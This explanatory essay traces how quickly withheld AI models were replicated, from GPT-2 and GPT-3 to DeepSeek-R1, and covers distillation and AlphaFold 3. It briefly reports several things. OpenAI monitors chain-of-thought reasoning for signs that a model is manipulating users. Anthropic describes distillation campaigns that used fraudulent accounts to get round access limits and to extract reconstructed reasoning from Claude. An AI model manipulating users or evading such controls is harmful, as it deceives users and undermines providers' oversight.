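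The other main complaint was that OpenAI had made the science less open. Researchers could not examine the full model, build on it or use it to develop defences unless OpenAI chose them as partners. Gokaslan and colleagues say they tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers about details of the model, without success. The Stanford report says researchers in partner programmes may also worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that an independent board decide who gets a model early.

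OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the essay *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, challenges the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself. It argues that what people use AI for matters more as AI grows more powerful.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told critics that the field needed historical examples to learn from. OpenAI's decisions that autumn fit this explanation. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding the full GPT-2 now offered little protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues had also concluded that secrecy could no longer work for GPT-2, because OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, which allowed motivated groups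 to replicate it.

Clark reconsidered the decision five years later. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark thought that people can be right about a future risk and still be unlikely to get its timing right. He warned against using imagined future harms to justify present policy. He still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor AI's progress more systematically.

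### GPT-3: 23 months to an open equivalent

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI again described the architecture and training settings, but this time it released no weights, even for smaller versions. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply.

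Ben Cottier wrote the Rethink Priorities study of what happened next. It covers nine models in detail and draws on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Its two main figures, seven months to a better model and 23 to an open equivalent, measure different things, as the sequence of events shows:

- December 2020 (7 months): DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model with 280 billion parameters, and tells nobody outside.
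- May 2021 (12 months): the South Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA, the first comparable model that anyone makes public.
- December 2021 (19 months): DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher.
- May 2022 (23 months): Meta offers the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who apply for them.

The 23-month figure is probably too low for a true open-weight equivalent. People needed Meta's approval to download OPT-175B. The model was also about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met Cottier's standard for "equally good". He later added that OPT-175B and the freely downloadable BLOOM were very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

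Technical difficulty accounts for only part of this wait. For about a year before Meta released OPT-175B, several companies could have released the weights of a model similar to GPT-3 but chose not to. Cottier counted nine such models that other developers had built by then, none with widely available weights. Some developers, like AI21 Labs, wanted to sell access. DeepMind and Google were also worried about misuse.

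Meta released its model partly in reaction to this secrecy. Its researchers complained that restricted access prevented others from studying how large models work and reducing their faults. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, made a similar argument. The Brown students had replicated GPT-2 partly because OpenAI would not release it. Withholding a model can therefore motivate others to release a replica, which shortens the delay.

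### Computing power and expertise

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing slowed the followers more than any other factor. His estimates for GPT-3 and Meta's copy are below, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
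| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because of better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the newer A100, which can calculate two and a half times as fast and has two and a half times as much memory. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier. Each new generation of chips lets more developers afford to copy the model, so a delay that depends on cost shrinks with time.

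EleutherAI's experience shows how much of an obstacle computing was. The volunteer group, which Leahy co-founded, set out to build an open GPT-3 (Open Source Initiative, *When hackers take on AI*). CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave it free computing, but not enough. GPT-NeoX-20B, the model the group finished in February 2022, used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3 and performed significantly worse. BigScience succeeded with BLOOM after French research agencies contributed €3 million worth of computing.

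Expertise was the next largest obstacle. Training a model across hundreds of chips produces faults that few engineers have experience in fixing. Cottier thought that only three to seven labs in the world had the staff and hardware to copy GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing. A developer with about $10 million, by the same estimate, could have afforded more mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

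### What difference did publication make?

OpenAI and DeepMind both appear to have delayed their papers as well as withholding the weights. Cottier, of Rethink Priorities, estimates the delays at four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher. He guessed that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and that testing the model and writing the paper needed about three of those months. DeepMind stated that it trained Gopher in November and December 2020. It published the paper 12 months later, and Cottier again allowed three months for testing and writing.

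The Gopher estimate is better supported because DeepMind gave the training dates, whereas Cottier had low confidence in his date for GPT-3. The three-month allowance is also a guess, and each month added to it shortens both delays by a month.

Some evidence suggests that the delays were deliberate. A senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the GPT-3 paper back, and described the stress of waiting while a rival might publish first. The evidence for Gopher is less direct. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said the lab withheld the code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier inferred that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

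He did estimate how soon someone else would have found GPT-3's abilities or scaling laws without OpenAI's papers: six months (90% interval: one to 18). Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as its developer adds parameters, data and computing. He began by asking when an observer in early 2020 should have expected a model that used as much computing as GPT-3, and combined three answers:

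- The average trend in training computing pointed to a date 25 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- Some models used about ten times as much computing as the trend predicted. If GPT-3 was one of these, it came only two months early. He gave this a weight of 50%.
- One researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had moved other labs forward by about 12 months. He gave this a weight of 20%.

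The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. The 25-month figure is itself an average of five readings, ranging from nine to 75 months, that Cottier took by extending lines on a chart. Leaving out the 75-month reading would lower the weighted average to about nine months.

Cottier then used his judgement to reduce the 11 months to six. A former Google engineer, Iulia Turc, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind were planning.

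He used the resulting number to estimate both how much GPT-3 sped up work at Google and DeepMind and how long anyone else would have taken to make the discovery. These questions are related but not the same, since a third company, for instance, could have made the discovery before Google or DeepMind.

OpenAI had published its scaling laws in January 2020, and DeepMind was already building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, so a rival might have built a similar model quickly even if GPT-3 had been kept secret. But nobody announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3. Cottier thought a year was more than enough time to build one, which suggests that the other projects started only after their developers had seen GPT-3. The six-month figure is best treated as an informed guess at how long complete secrecy might have delayed the followers' start.

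The evidence that publicity was the largest accelerator is also weak. Irving said GPT-3 gave DeepMind "an organizational push" to build larger models, but did not say whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or earlier inside knowledge. Cottier could not separate these causes, and was very unsure whether public excitement had changed any leading lab's plans.

OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and did not publish its usual blog post. For the next six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. They surged in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the API began posting examples of the model writing working software. A lab has much less control over what its customers publicize than over how it presents its own results.

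Cottier also estimated what developers gained or lost from smaller publication decisions:

- Publishing all of a model's training settings saves a follower about 8% of the total computing cost (1 to 20%).
- Without OpenAI's training code, EleutherAI took about two months longer (one to six months) and Meta about two weeks longer (one to six weeks).
- Without a ready-made dataset and the code to prepare one, EleutherAI lost about four weeks (one to ten weeks).

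These figures are rough. The study estimates in one place that using GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI two weeks, and in another that it saved a month. Cottier warned that many of his numbers could be off by a factor of ten, that all his cases came from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions relied more on argument and intuition than on evidence.

### Diffusion cascades

Cottier's idea of a diffusion cascade helps explain how followers caught up with a model whose weights they never saw. He scored, from 1 to 5, how much each kind of published material that drives a cascade had helped. Specialised training software got 5, details gathered from many papers got 4, and smaller models and datasets each got 3.

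The path from GPT-2 to OPT-175B shows the process:

1. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2's design and the weights of its smaller versions.
2. Nvidia built Megatron, a larger model based closely on GPT-2. It kept the weights but published the training code, called Megatron-LM, in September 2019. Free code of this kind encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips.
3. OpenAI kept the software it used to train GPT-3 private. In 2021, researchers filled the gap by extending Megatron-LM to run on thousands of chips, and explained in a paper how to set it up.
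4. EleutherAI collected a large public body of training text, called the Pile.
5. Meta trained OPT-175B with the help of Megatron-LM and part of the Pile. BigScience used Megatron-LM for BLOOM.

Meta already had Megatron-LM, so it could manage without OpenAI's code. This is why Cottier can give software his top score and still estimate that the absence of OpenAI's code delayed Meta by only two weeks.

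The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with GPT-2. Grover's makers withheld their largest model, but the Brown students built a copy of GPT-2 using Grover's code and the program for splitting text into tokens that OpenAI had released with its small models. The students then published their dataset, OpenWebText, which was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

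To slow a cascade, many developers would have to limit more than weights. That is difficult because they publish for different reasons. Nvidia sells chips, academics need to publish, and EleutherAI believed in openness. Limits would also slow some developers much more than others. Cottier was 90% confident that training code published long after a model's release would speed up the leading labs by no more than a month, because they already had their own. Less experienced teams benefited most, including those most likely to release their weights.

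### Why the two delays differed

Cost can explain much of why GPT-3 took so much longer to copy than GPT-2. OpenAI published its methods both times, so the delay wasn't due to secrecy about them. GPT-3 needed roughly 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. The Brown students' training run used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google donated. Even at 2022 prices, Meta's final run cost over 30 times as much, and its whole project about 120 times as much.

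The cost also determined who could copy each model. Students and hobbyists could copy GPT-2, and they had little to lose by releasing their copies. At first, only large companies, or partnerships that included them, could build something like GPT-3, and most of them preferred to keep it private. The high cost therefore delayed open weights both by making the model hard to build and by leaving the release decision to companies with reasons to refuse.

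Other differences may have mattered too. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2, which gave developers trying to replicate the full model working components and a baseline for comparison. It released no smaller versions of GPT-3, and the API gave many people enough access that they didn't need a replica. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

Image generation roughly fits the explanation that cheaper models spread faster. In 2022, the same year as OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public with similar abilities. Cottier estimated that Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3 and, on newer chips, cost perhaps one thirty-sixth as much. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI had also planned to release its model in stages, starting with a version on its own servers,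 but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

The cost of copying old models has continued to fall. Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a new copy of the smallest GPT-2 at that speed and price in May 2024. OpenAI had considered this version safe to release from the start and had withheld a larger one.

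### Which of these conditions still hold?

According to Rethink Priorities, the very high cost of training and the lack of openly published weights for existing models together limited the spread of GPT-3-like models. Training a leading model is still expensive, but companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai can now afford to train models that are months behind the best closed ones, and they publish the weights.

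The leading labs still withhold the weights of their best models. But a developer trying to catch up can now download a strong recent model from someone else and improve it, whereas in 2020 nobody could download anything close to GPT-3. Developers are also less reluctant to release their models than they were when nine models similar to GPT-3 stayed private, and several well-funded companies now do so as a matter of strategy.

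In 2020, Google and DeepMind held back because they doubted that large language models were worth the money. That doubt is also gone. A lab today could gain time by hiding a specific new technique, but it could not hide the general lesson that larger models trained on more data work better.

Finally, followers can use theft, leaks and distillation, which played no known part in the GPT-3 case. Cottier found no thefts or leaks of GPT-3-like models, though he expected the incentive to steal to grow. He did not examine distillation. Llama leaked only months after he finished his study, and developers can now distill far better closed models by training on their answers.

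Cottier predicted part of this change. He wrote that if computing became less of a barrier while the best models stayed closed, security and secrecy about methods would matter more, though limiting diffusion would be harder overall. He also gave a 70% chance that the top three developers would publish less in future.

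## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: an open counterpart in four months

OpenAI disclosed far less about its reasoning model o1 than it had about GPT-3, yet an open-weight developer caught up much sooner. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek posted the weights of R1, which scored similarly on many tests, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. An open counterpart to GPT-3 had taken 23 months. Because OpenAI kept o1's method secret as well as its weights, o1 is a better test of secrecy about methods than GPT-2 or GPT-3.

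### What o1 did that earlier models did not

Language models do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Earlier models could do this when a user asked, mostly by imitating worked examples that people had written. OpenAI instead trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and successful behaviour is made more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to notice its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones, and change its approach when one failed.

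o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each question, which gave developers two new ways to improve a model. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose from 1,000 answers.

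### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI published o1's scores, the general idea behind it, and the finding that results kept improving with more computing. It also published several sample chains of thought from o1-preview. In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain its learning algorithm, the problems it trained o1 on, or how it rewarded the answers.

Customers saw only a summary of o1's chain of thought, which the model wrote. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that API users still paid for the hidden tokens.

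OpenAI said it had weighed several factors in deciding not to show users the raw chain of thought, including user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. It argued that a chain of thought might reveal, for example, that a model was trying to manipulate its user. This works only if the model can write its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train it to keep them polite or within policy, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered text.

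Competitive advantage was the only reason OpenAI named that concerned rivals. Monitoring is a safety reason, but it is unrelated to other developers copying the model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in detail. DeepSeek started from its own DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

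The researchers first made an experimental model, R1-Zero. They gave V3-Base problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with one correct result and programming tasks with test cases. They gave it no worked solutions. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for following a set format.
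3. The program compares each reward with the average of the 16.
4. The training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each answer by its advantage, which is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

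where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. An older method, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to judge answers as the first one writes them. GRPO does without it, which saves memory and computing.

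Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown it how to check its work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 itself in four further stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions. These were correct answers from R1-Zero that human annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten.
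2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data at $294,000, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the earlier experiments on a smaller model. It also excludes V3-Base, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

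DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, along with six smaller models and a paper on the method. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper with the training cost and further details. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". OpenAI had kept its own method secret, but other labs now had a working method from DeepSeek.

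### How close R1 came to o1

The table lists R1's scores beside three sets of o1 scores. The first two columns of scores come from OpenAI's September announcement, and the last two come from DeepSeek's paper, which compares R1 with a version of the full o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
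| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | – | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 scored well above o1-preview on mathematics and contest programming, and about matched a five-week-old version of o1. It scored below even o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. These comparisons are approximate because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

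Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, that small changes in a prompt affected its answers, and that it was little better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested models on WeirdML, its own private benchmark of unusual problems, and found that neither R1 nor an improved version from May 2025 matched o1. It therefore took an open-weight developer four months to reproduce the approach and its best-known results, but reproducing all of o1's ability took much longer.

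### Why secrecy gained so little time

OpenAI's announcement of o1, even without the recipe, showed other labs that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a large investment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. The article also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement.

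Something similar had happened in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Researchers had also published most of the methods DeepSeek needed, including PPO in 2017 and chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. DeepSeek's own researchers had described GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. R1-Zero's rewards required little more than a program to check answers.

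Copying o1 was also cheap, unlike copying GPT-3. By 2025 DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and turning it into a reasoning model cost about a twentieth as much as training the base model. Keeping a method secret protects a lab for longer when rivals must spend heavily to test their guesses about it.

It is still unclear how much time the secrecy gained. DeepSeek was working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1, so it might have built something like R1 without the announcement, only later. If OpenAI had published its full method, DeepSeek might have finished sooner or come closer to o1 on unfamiliar problems. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when the project began. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its actual lead would have been longer than four months. Delaying the announcement further might have extended that lead, but OpenAI could not have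 sold o1 in the meantime.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's speed is that it trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In January 2025, news reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected this, according to GMT8 Press.

DeepSeek replied in the revised paper that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of that training. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

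The paper's account of R1-Zero is evidence against the strongest form of the accusation, that R1's reasoning was a copy of o1's. OpenAI did not sell o1's raw chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not have bought them to train on. And R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% through trial and error, with a program checking the answers. But V3-Base had already been trained on much worked reasoning, some of it probably from OpenAI's models. This may have made the trial and error more productive. DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books also covers only V3-Base, not every example DeepSeek later used for fine-tuning.

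OpenAI made further accusations in February 2026, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. This makes the original suspicion more plausible, but it does not show that such outputs were important to R1. Epoch AI mentions another kind of evidence, which comes from comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. This comparison suggests that DeepSeek moved from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give it, because it has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

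Based on the public evidence, DeepSeek probably benefited somewhat from OpenAI's outputs, but it also had a training method that worked without o1's hidden reasoning.

### How distillation works, and what hidden reasoning prevents

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns "Paris" a 90% chance and "Lyon" 5%, the student learns both numbers. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, in this case "Paris". The labs also call training on that text distillation, and it can work very well even though the text carries less information per token.

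DeepSeek showed this by fine-tuning six small Qwen and Llama models, without reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The table, based on figures Epoch AI collected, shows that the larger of these models retained much of R1's ability and the smaller ones less.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
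| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

These examples included the teacher model's chain of thought. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,000 tokens each, and a customer would never see most of those tokens if the developer hid the chain of thought. Hiding it therefore withholds the most direct material for training a reasoning model.

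Hiding a closed model's chain of thought still leaves followers other ways to use the model. They can have it write new tasks or grade a student model's attempts to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. They can also ask it to explain how it might have reached an answer, and a student model can learn from the explanation even if it differs from the real chain of thought. A lab that hides its own model's reasoning also cannot stop anyone from training on the reasoning of R1, which is free to download.

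### The labs' reports of large-scale distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
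| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Both would have been ways around a hidden chain of thought. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

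Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Fast Company Middle East reports a similar but smaller case at Google, in which one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works.

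Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in their infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since these companies compete with it and it uses the findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much they improved the resulting models.

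The dispute reached the White House in July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

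China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Some who follow open models closely also doubt that distillation explains so much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Chinese labs are not using Fable or other top models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He thinks it would cost too much and help too little, because models are unreliable graders. He reads Anthropic's report as evidence that DeepSeek tried something similar, but not that it had much effect.

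K3's uneven abilities are at least consistent with the accusation. It was much weaker at cyber attack than its general scores would suggest, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters are the reason. They block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would have obtained few on that subject. Moonshot may also have put less effort into that skill. But if The Decoder is right, filters against misuse can also delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because they keep other developers from obtaining the most useful training examples.

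### How far distillation lets followers keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI examines whether developers with a tenth of a leading lab's computing power can match that lab, and considers three ways they might compensate for having less.

Open-weight developers are unlikely to match the leading labs through better ideas alone. The leading labs can pay for more experiments and researchers, and they produced most of the major advances, including reasoning models.

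Copying published or leaked ideas helps followers, but leading labs copy from their rivals too. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out what works, even with copying.

Distillation helps followers most. A follower needs little data by the field's standards. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about four billion tokens, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch also looked at how much more computing a developer would need to match the small models distilled from R1 without using distillation. It seemed to be several times as much on GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The saving across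 a broad range of tasks is smaller. The open model Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold computing gap "several times" without closing it. If distillation were worth a factor of four, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would perform like one with two-fifths. Epoch calls its evidence patchy and does not convert the gain into months, so it does not directly estimate how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

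Epoch expects the largest savings where a follower wants one narrow skill. An attacker who wants a model only for writing exploits fits that description, which gives labs more reason to control who can buy answers in dangerous fields. Epoch also notes that labs could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers. Followers would then have to distil weaker ones, and they would still need their own reinforcement learning to build models that reason well across many tasks.

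### Less publication about methods since 2023

In 2022, Cottier forecast for Rethink Priorities that the leading labs would publish less, and they soon did. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores but omitted the model's size and training method, which the GPT-3 paper had included. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Its announcement of o1 followed the same pattern.

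Other labs have become similarly guarded. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* notes that frontier labs do not release architectural details, so it has to estimate model sizes. It puts GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion.

Google DeepMind had long published more freely than most companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers said the aim was mainly to protect Google's competitive position.

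A lab's products are often a better guide to its motives than its statements. A lab worried mainly about misuse would limit access to the dangerous ability, whether or not it published the method. OpenAI instead offered o1's new ability to ChatGPT users on the day it was announced and hid the means of reproducing it, as a company protecting a product would. With distillation, a lab can have both safety and commercial reasons to object. Anthropic argues that copies of its models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and it also loses business to them.

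Commercial secrecy can slow diffusion as much as secrecy for safety, but it is a poor substitute for a publication norm because it gives defenders no warning and lasts only while it is profitable. DeepSeek, for example, had few foreign customers to lose and gained worldwide attention by publishing. Commercial secrecy also reduces what a new norm could add. The leading labs already withhold most of their methods, and even with that secrecy, the lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026 was about four months.

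## AlphaFold 3 and toxin design: restricted publication in biology

OpenAI alone decided what to disclose about o1, but biologists usually publish in journals, whose editors can require authors to share code and data or allow them to withhold both. Authors can also leave sensitive material with an outside custodian, who decides which researchers may see it. In 2024 *Nature* let Google DeepMind publish its AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. In 2025 *Science* agreed to let a custodian hold the most sensitive parts of a study on screening DNA orders for toxins.

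### What DeepMind published and what it kept

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. The researchers tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures of a protein bound to a small molecule. The model succeeded about 76% of the time, placing the small molecule within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position. Quanta Magazine reported 52% for the best alternative and 42% for RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a competing academic model.

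Other developers could learn a great deal from the paper. DeepMind had trained the model on freely available data, and it published pseudocode, which describes the algorithms step by step for a programmer but cannot be run on a computer. It withheld the code and the weights, although it had released both for AlphaFold 2. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only on a free server, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day that later rose to 20. The server accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use it to model a new drug.

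DeepMind justified the server as the right balance between research access and commercial interests, according to *Nature* news coverage excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic was already using the model to look for drugs.

The biosecurity reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code came from the journal. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said that editors deciding whether authors may withhold code consider several factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind's own assessment gives this reason little support. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) report that the company consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that it could release the model safely,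 with no material increase in risk over similar tools already available. This conclusion was about the server, so it may not extend to downloadable weights. But the only restriction they attributed to biosecurity was a trial in which the server blocked a small number of viral proteins. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code.

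AlphaFold 3 is therefore good evidence of how long others take to rebuild a model from a detailed description. Its developer did not think the model was dangerous, so the case is poor evidence of whether such a delay prevents harm.

### The protest and the journal's defence

Ten scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest on 14 May, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of the month. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that nobody outside the company could check the paper's claims. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The server allowed too few predictions for large-scale testing and could not handle new drug-like molecules, which were central to the paper's claims. Turning the pseudocode into working software would take months,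 and researchers might still be unable to confirm that it behaved like the original.

Within days, after more than 500 people had signed, DeepMind conceded and promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months.

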